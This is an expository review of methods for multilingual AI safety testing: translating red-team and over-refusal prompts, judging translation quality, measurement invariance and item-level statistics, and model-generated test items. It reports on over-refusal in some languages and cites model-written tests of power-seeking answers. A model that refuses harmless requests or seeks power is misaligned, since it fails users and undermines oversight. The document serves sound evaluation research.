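Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) asked in *Who Pays More for Safety?* whether safety training makes models less helpful in some languages than in others. They sent harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts to four models and to altered copies that no longer tended to refuse, and a judge chose the more helpful reply. With Gemma 3, the altered copy's win rate was on average 19.3 points higher in other languages than in English, and with Qwen2.5 it was 10.9 points higher. With Llama 3.3 there was almost no difference, and with Qwen3 the win rate was higher in English.

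Gaikwad tested Llama 3.1 8B on HarmBench prompts and found no unsafe replies to 75 English prompts, but 35 (9.3%) to the 375 translated versions. Al Sahili and colleagues built a collection of translated tests for others to use.

| | Yoon and colleagues | Al Sahili and colleagues | Gaikwad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini, with GPT-4o for repairs | NLLB-200, an open translation system |
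| Automatic checks of the prompts | Two quality-estimation systems | Quality estimation, similarity scores, back-translation and a model judge | Agreement between two translation systems |
| Native speakers | Rated 50 prompts each in Korean and Chinese | Planned, with no results yet | None |
| Check on the scoring of replies | Translated replies into English and scored them again | None for the translated replies | None |

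Quality-estimation software predicts how good a translation is using only the source text and the translation. One such program scored Yoon and colleagues' translations between 0.77 (Chinese) and 0.83 (Korean), and they argue that this gap is far too small to explain the differences in helpfulness. That comparison is weak because the two gaps are in different units. The scores are also not calibrated across languages, as Al Sahili and colleagues point out. Native speakers rated the Chinese and Korean prompts almost equally faithful (4.78 and 4.76 out of 5), despite the gap in scores.

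Those ratings are the strongest check in any of the three studies, but they cover only two of the five languages, and nobody rated the Arabic, Thai or Vietnamese prompts. The samples are also small. If none of 50 prompts has a serious fault, up to about 6% of the full set could still have one (at that rate, the chance of drawing 50 sound prompts is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5%). *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) had people proofread a larger sample of 100 machine-translated prompts per language, with about 97% agreement. Even then, three faults in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 8.5%.

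Yoon and colleagues also translated the replies into English and had the judge score them again. The average result changed by less than one point, which shows that the judge was not simply worse at reading other languages. This check cannot detect faults in the prompts, however, because the target model had already answered them.

A further comparison used ordinary translated instructions that had nothing to do with safety. On these, Gemma's gap fell from 19.3 points to 6.2, and Qwen2.5's disappeared, so clumsy translation in general is unlikely to explain the gaps. But half of the XSTest prompts in the study depend on words with two meanings or on figures of speech, as in "How do I kill a Python process?" If a language has a separate verb for stopping a program, a correct translation no longer sounds dangerous. A literal translation may sound more dangerous than the original. Ordinary instructions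 seldom have this problem, so the comparison cannot rule it out as a cause of the gaps.

Gaikwad did the lightest check, keeping only prompts on which two translation systems roughly agreed. This changed each language's failure rate by at most 2.4 points, but the rates were only 6.7% to 10.7%. Two systems can also make the same mistake. Gaikwad acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate translation faults from classifier errors, and that no Yoruba speaker had read the six replies behind the 24% failure rate on one set of Yoruba prompts.

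The same paper's figures are not necessarily a lower bound, though it calls them one because the prompts were machine-translated. Translation errors can hide failures, but unnatural phrasing can also cause them, and the classifier may have flagged safe replies. The study does support its more modest claim to have found a gap between English and the other languages that deserves a proper test.

### Why a model is a weak check on a translation

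A second model can quickly check whether a translation is faithful, and it does catch gross errors, but it may misread a language in the same way as the translator. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) used OpenAI models to translate the requests and two other OpenAI models to judge the translations. The judges approved between 86.5% and 100% of them. To reduce the risk of shared errors, the study added a Google model as a judge for the less common languages and repeated part of the test with a different translator. Agreement among models still doesn't replace a check by someone who speaks the language.

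Measured translation quality also depends on how the evaluator checks it. Al Sahili and colleagues showed Gemma 3 12B each translation next to its English source, and it judged that 99.6% preserved the meaning. They then had the same model label prompts as harmful or harmless one at a time. Of the prompts it labeled harmful in English, it labeled 6.7% harmless in translation. A judge that sees the English can read the intended meaning into a vague translation, but the target model can't, because it sees only the translation.

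The true share of lost intent probably lies between these figures. Gemma agreed with the official labels on only 88.7% of the English prompts, so some of the 6.7% comes from its own inconsistency. Its accuracy on translations was up to 3.5 points lower, which Al Sahili and colleagues take as a rough indication of how much translation changed the prompts. They also found that 1.2% of the translations were still in English, despite passing every format check. Gemma later judged the target models' replies too, so any weakness it has in Bengali or Thai could affect both the translation check and the target models' scores.

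Thellmann and colleagues measured directly how well models find translation errors by comparing the spans of text that a model marked with those that the professional marked. Two spans matched if their overlap covered at least 80% of the shorter one. In one German example, the professional's span was 60 characters long, the other was 40, and they shared 34. They matched because 34 is 85% of 40.

The result is an F1 score, the measure Bean and colleagues used to check their screening of papers. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the model's spans that matched one of the professional's, and recall is the share of the professional's spans that the model found. Suppose the professional marks 100 error spans and the model marks 60, of which 44 match. Precision is 73%, recall is 44%, and F1 is 0.55.

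GPT-5.2, the best annotator, had an average recall of 0.44 and an F1 of 0.55. xCOMET-XXL had an F1 of 0.28, and the other three models scored between 0.13 and 0.23. Some of the disagreement is about where an error begins and ends, or whether something is an error at all. With only one professional per language, there is no way to know how closely two would have agreed.

GPT-5.2 did much better at the simpler task of detecting whether an item contained any error, with an F1 of 0.95. But the professionals marked about six error spans per item, so most items probably had at least one error, and a checker that flagged every item would also have scored well. A safety evaluator needs to know specifically whether an error changed the request in the prompt.

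Model checks can also reject good prompts. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, translated parts of harmful requests into Chinese or Spanish and used a model to check whether each result kept the original intent. The model rejected 24 English prompts that were identical to their originals, all of them about copyright. It often gave no verdict on prompts about chemical and biological harm, one of the most serious categories in the sample. As a result, 14 of the 17 requests in that category dropped out of the study, as did every copyright request. The final 190 requests may be well translated, but they no longer represent the original sample. An evaluator who filters prompts this way should count how many are removed from each category and have a person read those on which the model gave no verdict.

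Even a useful filter misses some errors. Suppose a model check finds 44% of the 200 garbled Swahili prompts, and the evaluator repairs those 88. The other 112 remain in the test, and the measured failure rate rises from 12% to 13.3%, still below the 15% that clean translations would give. If the check raised no false alarms, about one in eight of the 912 prompts that passed it is garbled, so a Swahili speaker still has to read a sample of them. The 44% is only a stand-in, because a lost intent may be easier to spot than a typical translation error.

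## Checking that a translated test measures the same thing

Even when a Swahili speaker confirms that each translated prompt asks for the same thing as the English one, the translation can be easier to refuse, harder to judge, or unlike anything a Swahili speaker would request. A failure rate of 12.5% in Swahili may therefore not mean the same as 12.5% in English. Psychologists face this problem whenever they translate an exam or a personality test, and they have rules for translating and statistical methods for checking the result.

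### The International Test Commission's guidelines

The standard reference is the International Test Commission's *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017), which has 18 guidelines in six groups. The Commission treats translation as only one part of adapting a test. Besides choosing words that keep the meaning, somebody has to decide whether the test can measure the same construct in the second culture, change the format where necessary and check the finished version.

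| Group | What the test's developers should do | In the Swahili test |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-condition (1–3) | Get the rights holder's permission; check that the construct and content overlap enough in both populations; minimise irrelevant cultural and linguistic differences | Ask whether Swahili speakers make such requests, and whether the requests are as harmful where they live |
| Test development (4–8) | Choose suitable experts; use a suitable translation design; show that items and instructions mean the same; show that formats, scoring categories and procedures suit both populations; run a pilot | Have Swahili speakers who know the safety policy check the prompts and the rubric, then try them on a few models |
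| Confirmation (9–12) | Use a relevant and large enough sample; give statistical evidence of equivalence; show that the adapted test is reliable and valid; link the score scales by a sound method | Run both versions on many models and look for prompts that behave differently |
| Administration (13–14) | Avoid language problems caused by the materials or the way of responding; keep testing conditions the same | Use the same randomness settings and number of attempts in both languages |
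| Scores and interpretation (15–16) | Interpret group differences in the light of all relevant information; compare scores only as far as the evidence of equivalence allows | Don't call the model less safe in Swahili on the strength of two percentages |
| Documentation (17–18) | Record every change and the evidence for equivalence; give users guidance | Publish the translation system, the edits and the prompts dropped |

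These guidelines assume that the test-takers are people who speak the language. In a safety test, the same model takes every version, and the prompts represent requests from the language's speakers. The evaluator therefore needs a sample of prompts that resemble what Swahili speakers ask and a sample of models to try them on.

The second guideline, on overlap, is the one that a translation pipeline is most likely to skip. A request for help forging a prescription makes sense only where pharmacies require one. Where they sell the drug without one, the translated prompt may be accurate and still describe a request that nobody makes.

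The sixth guideline is to provide evidence that items have a similar meaning in each population, and for some tests a literal translation is the wrong way to achieve that. Judd, Colon and colleagues (2023), in *Neuropsychological Application of the International Test Commission's (ITC) Guidelines*, applied the guidelines to tests of memory, perception and other mental abilities. They point out that such items often need to demand similar mental work, so an adapter may match words by length or familiarity rather than meaning. Similarly, a translated safety prompt should carry the same harmful intent as the original and disguise it to the same degree.

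Using the same settings can also create different test conditions in each language. Evaluators usually limit the length of a reply in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, and Swahili often needs more tokens than English for the same content. The same limit can therefore cut a Swahili reply short before it reaches the harmful detail.

### Translation designs

In forward translation, a translator writes the Swahili version and bilingual reviewers compare it with the English. Like a model judge that sees the English, the reviewers may not notice when a translation is vague.

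Back translation adds a second translator, who turns the Swahili back into English without seeing the original. The evaluator then compares the two English texts. An evaluator who speaks no Swahili can make this comparison, but a skilled back-translator may turn poor Swahili into good English, which hides the fault. Word-for-word translation errors can also go undetected. If the translator renders "hot-wire a car" with the Swahili words for "hot" and "wire", the back-translator may well write "hot-wire" again, although the Swahili makes no sense. A language model is especially likely to repair a garbled prompt because it is good at guessing what a writer meant. Back translation also raises false alarms, since a natural Swahili phrase can come back as different English wording.

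The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, prefers double translation, in which two people translate the text independently and a third reconciles their versions. The OECD's *Translation and Verification of the Survey Materials*, a chapter on a tablet version of PISA in six countries, gives two advantages of this method. All three work with both the source and the translation, whereas in back translation only the first translator sees both at once. They also find disagreements directly in the target language.

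PISA adds a second source version, in French. Translators who work only from English tend to copy its idioms and sentence structure, and the French version shows them which features are essential. The OECD has also found that translating into French first exposes errors in the English that the item writers had missed. A second source version could help safety evaluators too. A French translator faced with the slang verb "roofie" would probably have to write out "put a drug in someone's drink", and the Swahili translator could then see what meaning the prompt must keep.

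Independent verifiers then check each national version. Only Wolof, in Senegal, needed a full translation, and its verifier compared the text with the source sentence by sentence. Under the OECD's *PISA 2025 Technical Standards*, such a check should establish that the two versions have the same meaning, the same quantity and quality of information, a similar register, and the same pattern of references and matching words.

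Survey researchers often use team translation. Several translators write drafts and discuss them with a reviewer and a subject expert, and one person settles the remaining disputes. This suits safety prompts well, because a translator may not know which detail makes a chemistry question dangerous, and a chemist who does may not speak the target language.

An evaluator who cannot afford two human translators can approximate double translation by using two different translation systems and having a Swahili speaker compare both drafts with the English. The speaker can look closely where the drafts differ, but a prompt may be mistranslated even where they agree.

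The last step before the main test is a pilot. The OECD uses a field trial partly to check that the items work in every country and that the translations are correct. In the tablet version of PISA, 35 of 45 maths items and 22 of 35 reading items went on from the trial to the main survey. A safety evaluator can pilot prompts on a few models and read the replies, which often reveal faults. For example, if several models respond to a car-theft prompt with tips for warming up an engine, the translation is wrong. The pilot should exclude the target model, because dropping prompts based on its replies would change its score.

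### Levels of measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if it relates to the property it measures in the same way in every group. Psychologists usually distinguish four levels of invariance, and each level includes those above it in the table.

| Level | What is the same in both languages | What it allows an evaluator to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same groups of items measure the same tendencies | No scores yet; only the general pattern |
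| Metric | Each item also separates safer from less safe models equally well | Whether two models differ more in Swahili than in English |
| Scalar | Each item is also equally difficult for equally safe models | Average safety in Swahili and English |
| Strict | The random scatter in the replies is also the same | The precision of the scores; most comparisons don't need this |

Full scalar invariance is rare, so testers usually settle for partial invariance. They link the two scales through the items that work the same way in both languages, and give the other items separate values in each language. This requires enough linking items. In PISA 2022, 35 of the 87 reading items needed separate values in Viet Nam. The OECD concluded that it could not establish a strong link to the international scale and published the country's reading results with a warning.

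Changing a test's format can also make its results hard to compare with earlier ones. When Jordan moved from paper to computer tests, most of the linking items in reading and science needed new values, and the OECD's reviewers recommended comparing only the maths results with earlier years. Safety evaluators should expect the same kind of problem when they replace the rubric or the judge between versions of a test.

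An evaluator can claim that the model gives forbidden help to Swahili speakers 12.5% of the time without establishing invariance, because the claim involves no comparison with English. It does require good Swahili prompts and a good Swahili judge. The evaluator needs scalar invariance to claim that the model is less safe in Swahili than in English, or to apply the 12% release limit to the Swahili result if that limit came from experience with the English test.

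### Finding the items that changed

Differential item functioning (DIF), which Stewart and colleagues looked for in HarmBench, is a failure of invariance in a single item. An unusual drop or rise in the score on one prompt in Swahili would be DIF, but an overall drop would not, because the model may really be less safe in that language.

The Mantel–Haenszel method tests for DIF by comparing test-takers with the same overall standing. Suppose an evaluator runs the English and Swahili tests on many models and sorts the results by how often each model refuses the other prompts in the same language. The results for one prompt are as follows.

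| Overall standing | Refusals in English | Refusals in translation | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | (60 × 70) / (40 × 30) = 3.5 |
| Stronger models | 90 of 100 | 75 of 100 | (90 × 25) / (10 × 75) = 3.0 |

The odds of refusal are the number of refusals divided by the number of other replies, or 60/40 for the weaker models in English. The method combines the two rows, dividing each product by the 200 replies in its row:

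(4,200/200 + 2,250/200) / (1,200/200 + 750/200) = 32.25 / 9.75 ≈ 3.3.

For models of equal standing, the odds of refusing the prompt are therefore about 3.3 times as high in English as in translation. The refusal rates themselves differ by less. The weaker models refuse twice as often in English, and the stronger ones 1.2 times as often. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. The US testing organisation ETS converts the ratio to its own scale by taking the natural logarithm and multiplying by 2.35, which gives 2.8 here. It treats anything above 1.5 as large if it is also statistically reliable. If the 400 replies were independent, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference, because the test statistic is 24.6 and the threshold is 3.84.

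The evaluator needs to sort models separately within each language, by their scores in that language. If the evaluator sorted them by their English scores alone, a general drop in Swahili scores would give almost every prompt a high ratio, and the faulty prompts would not stand out.

The ratio also does not show why the prompt's results changed. The translation may have lost the harmful intent, the topic may be unfamiliar in Swahili, or the judge may misread the replies. A person has to read the prompt to find out.

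The method averages across levels of standing, so it can miss a prompt that is harder in translation for weak models and easier for strong ones. It also needs both refusals and failures at every level, which is a problem when models refuse nearly everything. In the largest study of DIF in safety prompts, the calculation failed for about 32% of the combinations of prompt and language.

### A statistical model with a term for each explanation

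That study, by Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, relied mainly on item response theory, the family of statistical models that Stewart and colleagues applied to HarmBench. The version with two parameters per item gives each prompt a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. Zhang and colleagues added terms for language:

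P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)].

- α is the prompt's discrimination.
- θ is the target model's general safety.
- δ is how much safer or less safe that model is in this language.
- β is the prompt's difficulty in English.
- γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole.
- τ is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. This is the DIF.

Take a prompt with α = 2 and β = −0.5, and a target model with θ = 1. In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition, so x is 2 × 1.5 = 3 and the model replies safely 95% of the time. In Swahili, suppose that δ = −0.2 and γ = 0.3. If the prompt has no DIF (τ = 0), x falls to 2 and the rate to 88%. If τ is 1, x falls to 0 and the rate to 50%. Of that 45-point drop, seven points come from the language as a whole and 38 from something specific to this prompt.

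The odds ratio of 3.3 in the Mantel–Haenszel example corresponds to a τ of about 0.6 at a discrimination of 2, because the natural logarithm of 3.3 is about 1.2, and dividing that by 2 gives 0.6.

Data alone cannot separate γ from τ, because raising γ by 0.5 and lowering every τ by 0.5 leaves the predictions unchanged. The evaluator must therefore choose some prompts as anchors and assume that their τ is about zero. Zhang and colleagues chose 40 anchors from the prompts with safe-reply rates between 5% and 95%, taking those that differed least between English and the other languages on a standard DIF test. For the remaining 275 prompts, they used a statistical assumption that pulls each τ towards zero unless the data clearly support a large value.

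### What the method found in MultiJail

Zhang and colleagues applied this model to MultiJail, a test with 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. They tested 61 configurations, each a language model with particular randomness settings. Every configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, producing 1.9 million replies. GPT-5.2 judged the replies.

The results contradict the common finding that models are least safe in languages with little training data. The failure rate was highest in English for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok models and all four of DeepSeek's.

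Individual prompts also behaved differently across languages. The typical gap (τ) was 0.46 in either direction. At the average discrimination of 2.72, that gap would lower a safe-reply rate of 95% to 84%, or raise it to 98.5%. The gaps were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.90 between estimates from two halves of the data. Accounting for them also improved predictions of held-out replies.

Translation quality explained very little of this variation. Scores from automatic quality software correlated with the gaps at about −0.10, explaining about 1% of the variance. Native speakers also rated all 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations from 1 to 5, and their ratings had almost no correlation with the gaps (−0.01).

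Yet the same native speakers rated 40 translations as poor or unintelligible and noted clear problems in another 66. Together these made up 11% of the rated pairs, although MultiJail's translations were supposed to be native. The 50 pairs with the most extreme gaps included six severe mistranslations, when about two would be expected by chance.

In Bengali, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", and a question about selling drugs to children had become one about selling them medicine. In Chinese, drugging someone's drink had become secretly drinking it. These errors made the requests less harmful, but the prompts drew *more* unsafe verdicts in translation and so counted as harder. For the Bengali car prompt, 57% of the verdicts were unsafe. The rubric probably contributed, because both of its "safe" grades required a refusal and it had no grade for a harmless answer to a harmless question.

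Some perfectly translated pairs also had extreme gaps. The native speakers examined 30 of these pairs and thought that 12 involved a cultural or conceptual mismatch. One was a Bengali request for someone's US Social Security number, an identifier that many countries don't have. The sample is small, and the speakers knew they were looking for an explanation, so mismatch is a plausible cause of the gaps but not an established one.

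### Why rare faults can matter for an item but not for the average

These findings seem to conflict with those from capability tests. Thellmann and colleagues found that scores were about 6 to 11 points lower on items with translation errors. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, 2026) tested about 100 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters on translated maths and general knowledge tests. After adjusting for each language's overall difficulty, they found significant DIF in 48% of the maths items and 32% of the knowledge items. Swahili had the highest rate on the knowledge test (69%) and tied with Telugu for the highest on the maths test (63%). Across both tests, the average shift was equivalent to about 22 percentage points.

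This is partly because the studies measured different things. Dhar and colleagues counted shifts in either direction and from any cause, including culture and the models' grasp of the language, and did not rate the translations. Zhang and colleagues asked how closely the shifts follow translation quality. Many prompts could shift a lot even if translation quality explained only a few of the shifts.

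The 22-point figure also applies to items that a model gets right half the time, where a change in difficulty has the largest effect. A shift of one unit in x lowers a rate of 50% to 27%, but a rate of 95% to 87.5%. Models refuse most safety prompts, so the same shift lowers the score by fewer points, although in the 95% example it more than doubles the failure rate, from 5% to 12.5%.

The effect of translation faults on a test's average also depends on how common they are. Thellmann and colleagues' best annotator marked at least one error in 63% of items, so even a moderate effect per item changed the average by several points. In MultiJail, only 40 of the 945 rated translations (4.2%) were poor or unintelligible. The average gap was 0.58 for these and 0.13 for good translations, a difference of 0.45, which raises the average gap across all prompts by only 0.042 × 0.45 = 0.02.

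It explains little of the variance for the same reason. A group that makes up a share f of the prompts and differs from the rest by d contributes f(1 − f)d² to the variance. Here that is 0.042 × 0.958 × 0.45² = 0.008. If the gaps had a standard deviation of 1, this would be 0.8% of their variance, close to the 1% that the study reports. But the Bengali car prompt alone had a gap of 8.2. Such cases are even harder to see in the correlations, because Zhang and colleagues calculated those from ranks, and the largest gap ranks first no matter how large it is.

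Weak measures of translation quality may also have lowered the correlation. The software's scores agreed only slightly with the native speakers' ratings, with average correlations of 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and 0.09 in Chinese. One person rated each language, so the human ratings also contain error. However, the correlation was similar, about −0.02, on XSafety, another multilingual safety test, whose creators used Google Translate. That estimate is noisier because it comes from a single reply per prompt.

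The 1% figure is good evidence that differences in translation quality don't explain most of the gaps in MultiJail, but it doesn't show that a new machine translation is safe to use. If 200 of the 1,000 Swahili prompts have lost their harmful meaning, f is 20% instead of 4%, and the faults will also affect the average.

### Where the statistics can mislead

DIF results don't show an error that shifts every prompt equally. Suppose the translation system makes all 1,000 Swahili prompts sound formal, and the target models comply with formal requests more often. No prompt stands out from the others, so the statistical model attributes the whole effect of the translation to the language (γ) or to the target models' weakness in it (δ). A second, independent translation of the same prompts can expose this kind of error. If the failure rate drops across all the prompts with the new version, the original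 wording was at least part of the cause.

Flawed anchors cause a related problem. If most of the anchors have become harder in translation, the method treats the added difficulty as normal for the language, so sound prompts look unusually easy. Zhang and colleagues tested their procedure for selecting anchors on simulated data in which they knew which prompts had DIF. The table gives the share of the 40 chosen anchors that were flawed.

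| Share of all prompts with DIF | Equally often in both directions | In a mix like MultiJail's | All harder in translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 17.3% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 27.0% | 60.4% |

In the worst case, the procedure did worse than choosing anchors at random, which would have given about 50% flawed ones. The middle column is not fully independent, because the researchers took its mix of gaps from estimates that already depended on their anchors. The right-hand column is a particular concern for machine translation, since a system that regularly softens requests will shift many prompts in the same direction. Dhar and colleagues' figures of 32% and 48% also suggest that DIF can be common enough to cause problems. Native speakers should therefore check the anchors first.

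The formula also assumes metric invariance, meaning that a prompt separates safer from less safe models equally well in every language. There is evidence against this assumption. On capability tests, Dhar and colleagues found that discrimination was much less consistent across languages than difficulty. Zhang and colleagues checked MultiJail separately and found signs of unequal discrimination in an average of 3.0 of nine languages for the anchors and 5.6 for other prompts. With so many replies, even small differences can be statistically significant, but some of the estimated gaps may be differences in discrimination.

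The results also depend on using English as the reference. The car-theft prompt was among the 15 largest gaps in seven languages, which suggests that its English wording was unusually easy to refuse. When Zhang and colleagues used other languages as the reference, the lists of the 100 most extreme gaps shared only about 55 prompts on average, though this is far more than expected by chance. A prompt's place on such a list therefore does not prove that its translation is at fault.

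Judging errors can also look like differential item functioning (DIF). For the 100 largest gaps, judges disagreed in 17.7% of cases about whether a reply was safe, compared with 9.8% for the rest.

Language models are also not an independent sample of test-takers. The 61 configurations came from 16 base models. Settings of the same model differed in estimated safety by 0.04 on average, about a tenth of the difference between models with similar failure rates, so the extra configurations add very little information about how models in general behave. English was the least safe language for six of the 16 base models, four of them Grok models. Repeating the analysis with one configuration per base model gave nearly the same results, but the 16 are still not independent, because they came from five developers and models from one developer often share training data and methods.

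An evaluator with only one target model can still look for DIF by running the English and Swahili prompts on openly available models from different developers. The results will show which prompts a Swahili speaker should read first. In MultiJail, severe mistranslations were about three times as common among the 50 most extreme pairs as expected by chance. But those pairs included only six of the 40 translations that native speakers had rated poor or unintelligible, so the Swahili speaker should also read a random sample of the prompts whose results look normal.

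## Generating test questions and red-team prompts with a model

Even a perfect translation keeps the faults of the English prompt. In the Swahili test, a generator wrote 600 of the 1,000 English requests, so more than half of the score depends on what that model wrote. Most generated items look sound when a person reads them one at a time, but some of the worst faults are visible only in the whole set.

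### How a pipeline works

A typical pipeline has six steps:

1. Behaviour description: the evaluator explains what the items should test, such as willingness to help with forged documents.
2. Examples: the evaluator adds some hand-written items or source texts. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), the generator receives older red-team prompts and reports of real AI incidents, and has to write new requests about the same or related harms.
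3. Sampling: the generator writes many more items than the test needs, usually with randomness set high so that they differ.
4. Filtering: a model discards items that look irrelevant or mislabelled.
5. Answer key: in a multiple-choice test, the key is the option that shows the behaviour. For a red-team prompt, it is usually just the assumption that a safe model would refuse.
6. Human spot check: people read a sample of the items that remain.

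The instructions for generating prompts limit the conclusions a test can support. For one category of SSP-Bench, the instructions require direct requests of one to three sentences, with no role play or hypothetical framing. Results on these prompts are weak evidence about how a model responds to long or disguised requests.

A spot check also depends on what the reviewers are asked. For *Membrane* (2026), a model wrote 320 harmless counterparts to attacks, and three of the researchers rated 100 of them. They answered separately whether complying would cause real harm, whether the request looked harmful, and whether a user might plausibly send it. No item was rated harmful by a majority, and the reviewers found all 100 plausible. Separate questions matter because a prompt can look dangerous when it is harmless, or be dangerous but unlike anything a user would send.

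### The 154 datasets of 2022

The best-known early example is *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2023), which Anthropic first released in December 2022. It presents 154 model-written datasets on subjects such as personality, politics and risks from advanced AI.

For 133 of these, a model received a short description of a person, such as "is agreeable", and wrote 5,000 statements that this person would agree with and 5,000 that they would disagree with. A second model, trained to predict which replies people prefer, estimated how likely each "agree" or "disagree" label was to be right, and the researchers kept up to 500 of the highest-scoring statements for each label. Three crowdworkers then rated each item in a sample from every dataset. The majority agreed with 95.5% of the labels, and the average relevance rating was 4.4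 out of 5.

Another 16 datasets contained multiple-choice questions about advanced AI, for example to test whether a model chooses answers that express a desire for power. The researchers wrote ten examples for each behaviour, and crowdworkers wrote questions for comparison. Reviewers agreed with 93% of the labels on the model-written questions and 97% on the human-written ones.

Perez and colleagues also expanded a test of gender bias from 60 hand-written sentences to about 3,000. The larger version gave similar results with narrower intervals. This is better evidence than a label check because it compares what the two tests measure. It also took more work, because the researchers spent 40 hours developing the pipeline.

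They also reported that the filter tended to select the most typical examples, which reduced variety. When asked for statements that someone who shares the philosopher Derek Parfit's beliefs would reject, the generator often produced ones like "I support slavery". The label is correct, but nearly everyone would reject that statement, so rejecting it isn't evidence of agreement with Parfit.

### What a re-examination found in 2024

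A 2024 re-examination compared models' answers to the human-written and model-written questions about advanced AI. The set had about 24,500 questions in 16 categories, and people had written roughly a third of them. The results for the two kinds differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku, although a model should have answered them similarly if both kinds measured the same property equally well. The differences were statistically significant in 14 of the 16 categories. In the most extreme case, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

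This doesn't prove that the model-written questions were worse. A model grader, GPT-4o mini, rated their quality 8.1 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.2 for the human-written ones. The researchers' spot checks broadly supported these grades, though a model grader may also give higher grades to text written in a model's style.

The gap also shrank to two or three points when the researchers regenerated the questions with a newer model, which suggests that the 2022 generator caused part of it. But it shrank that far only after they told the newer model which topics the human-written questions covered, so some of the original gap may have come from differences in topic. The researchers left the topic instructions out of their final version because the human-written questions didn't cover every relevant topic either.

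The 25% and 88% scores need particular caution because the re-examination also found that the answer key for the power-seeking category was inverted. Inverting a key turns a score of 88% into 12%. If the inverted key affected only one of the two sets and had not been corrected when the researchers compared them, the real gap was 13 points instead of 63. The case shows how far bad items can move a score, but it is weak evidence about how much Haiku seeks power.

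### Faults that a label check finds and faults that it misses

| Fault | Example | Effect on the failure rate | Does a label check find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | The key marks the cautious answer as power-seeking | Either way | Yes |
| Ambiguous item | Both answers could show the behaviour | Either way | Usually, if several people rate the item |
| Harmless item | A "harmful" request for adult dating tips | Rises if any helpful answer counts as a failure; falls if only harmful help counts | Only if reviewers consider what harm an answer would do |
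| Near-duplicates | Ten requests to forge ten slightly different prescriptions | Either way, and the interval is too narrow | No |
| Narrow coverage | No requests about self-harm | Falls if the model is weak on the missing topic | No |
| Stock phrasing | Every request openly names the crime | Probably falls, because the harm is easy to recognise | No |

Current pipelines can produce very few wrong labels. *ATBench* (2026) contains 1,000 generated records of agents' actions, each labelled safe or unsafe. Five members of the research team checked the full set, with two reviewing each record, and changed five labels. The reviewers could see the original labels, which may have made them less likely to disagree, but even several times as many errors would have had little effect on an average.

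Harmless items can have a much larger effect. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise Chu and colleagues' set of 160 "harmful" prompts for including harmless ones. Without any attack, the set produced success rates of 31% to 52%, depending on the model, and the rates reached 80% to 94% in categories such as adult content.

Near-duplicates make a test look larger than it is. According to *Intent Laundering* (2026), more than 45% of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used safety dataset, are nearly identical to others in the set. Suppose the 600 generated Swahili items are 120 ideas in five versions each, and results for versions of the same idea have a correlation of 0.8. The effective number of items is 600 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 143. At a failure rate of 12.5%, an evaluator who treated all 600 items as independent would calculate a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, when the correct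 figure is 2.8.

The clearest measurements of narrow coverage come from outside safety. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared maths problems written by people and by six models. Problems that only require a calculation made up 49% of the human-written set and 81% of the generated one. Problems that require analysis and problems that require connecting ideas each fell below 1% in the generated set. If the same thing happens with safety prompts, a model will mainly write the most common kind of request and almost none of the rare ones.

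More randomness is unlikely to fix this. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) found in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* that stories by ten models were more alike than stories by people. Raising the randomness setting or telling the models what to avoid made little difference.

Stock phrasing is also a problem in older safety sets. *Intent Laundering* criticises their heavy use of "triggering cues", wording that makes the harm obvious and the request unrealistic. An evaluator can check for uneven coverage by counting the items under each policy rule, for near-duplicates by grouping similar prompts, and for stock phrasing by listing the most frequent phrases.

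### How synthetic prompts compare with human ones

Generated prompts can be easier or harder than human-written ones, depending on the generator's instructions. *NodeSyn* (2026) compared human-written prompts with generic synthetic prompts and with synthetic prompts based on a detailed tree of topics. On medical advice, where a reply without the required disclosure counted as a failure, four models failed on about 6% of the generic prompts and nearly 30% of the topic-tree prompts. In another comparison, one model failed on 9.89% of the topic-tree prompts, more than five times its rate on the human-written ones.

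NodeSyn's prompts are evidently better at finding failures. But a higher failure rate does not make a test more accurate, because the prompts may be unusually difficult. An evaluator cannot use either failure rate, 6% or 30%, to determine how often patients would receive a bad answer.

For tests of knowledge, researchers can check whether models that do well on human-written questions also do well on generated ones. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) found a correlation of 0.743 between the two sets of scores when several models had written the questions. In one case, GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions so easy that almost every model scored near 100%, and the correlation was only 0.276. A safety test whose prompts every model refuses would also fail to distinguish between models.

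Human and automated attackers find different weaknesses, so an evaluator who uses only one can miss failures that the other would find. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that automated attacks succeeded more often than human ones on most challenges, especially those that reward systematic search. People sometimes did better on challenges that required a creative approach.

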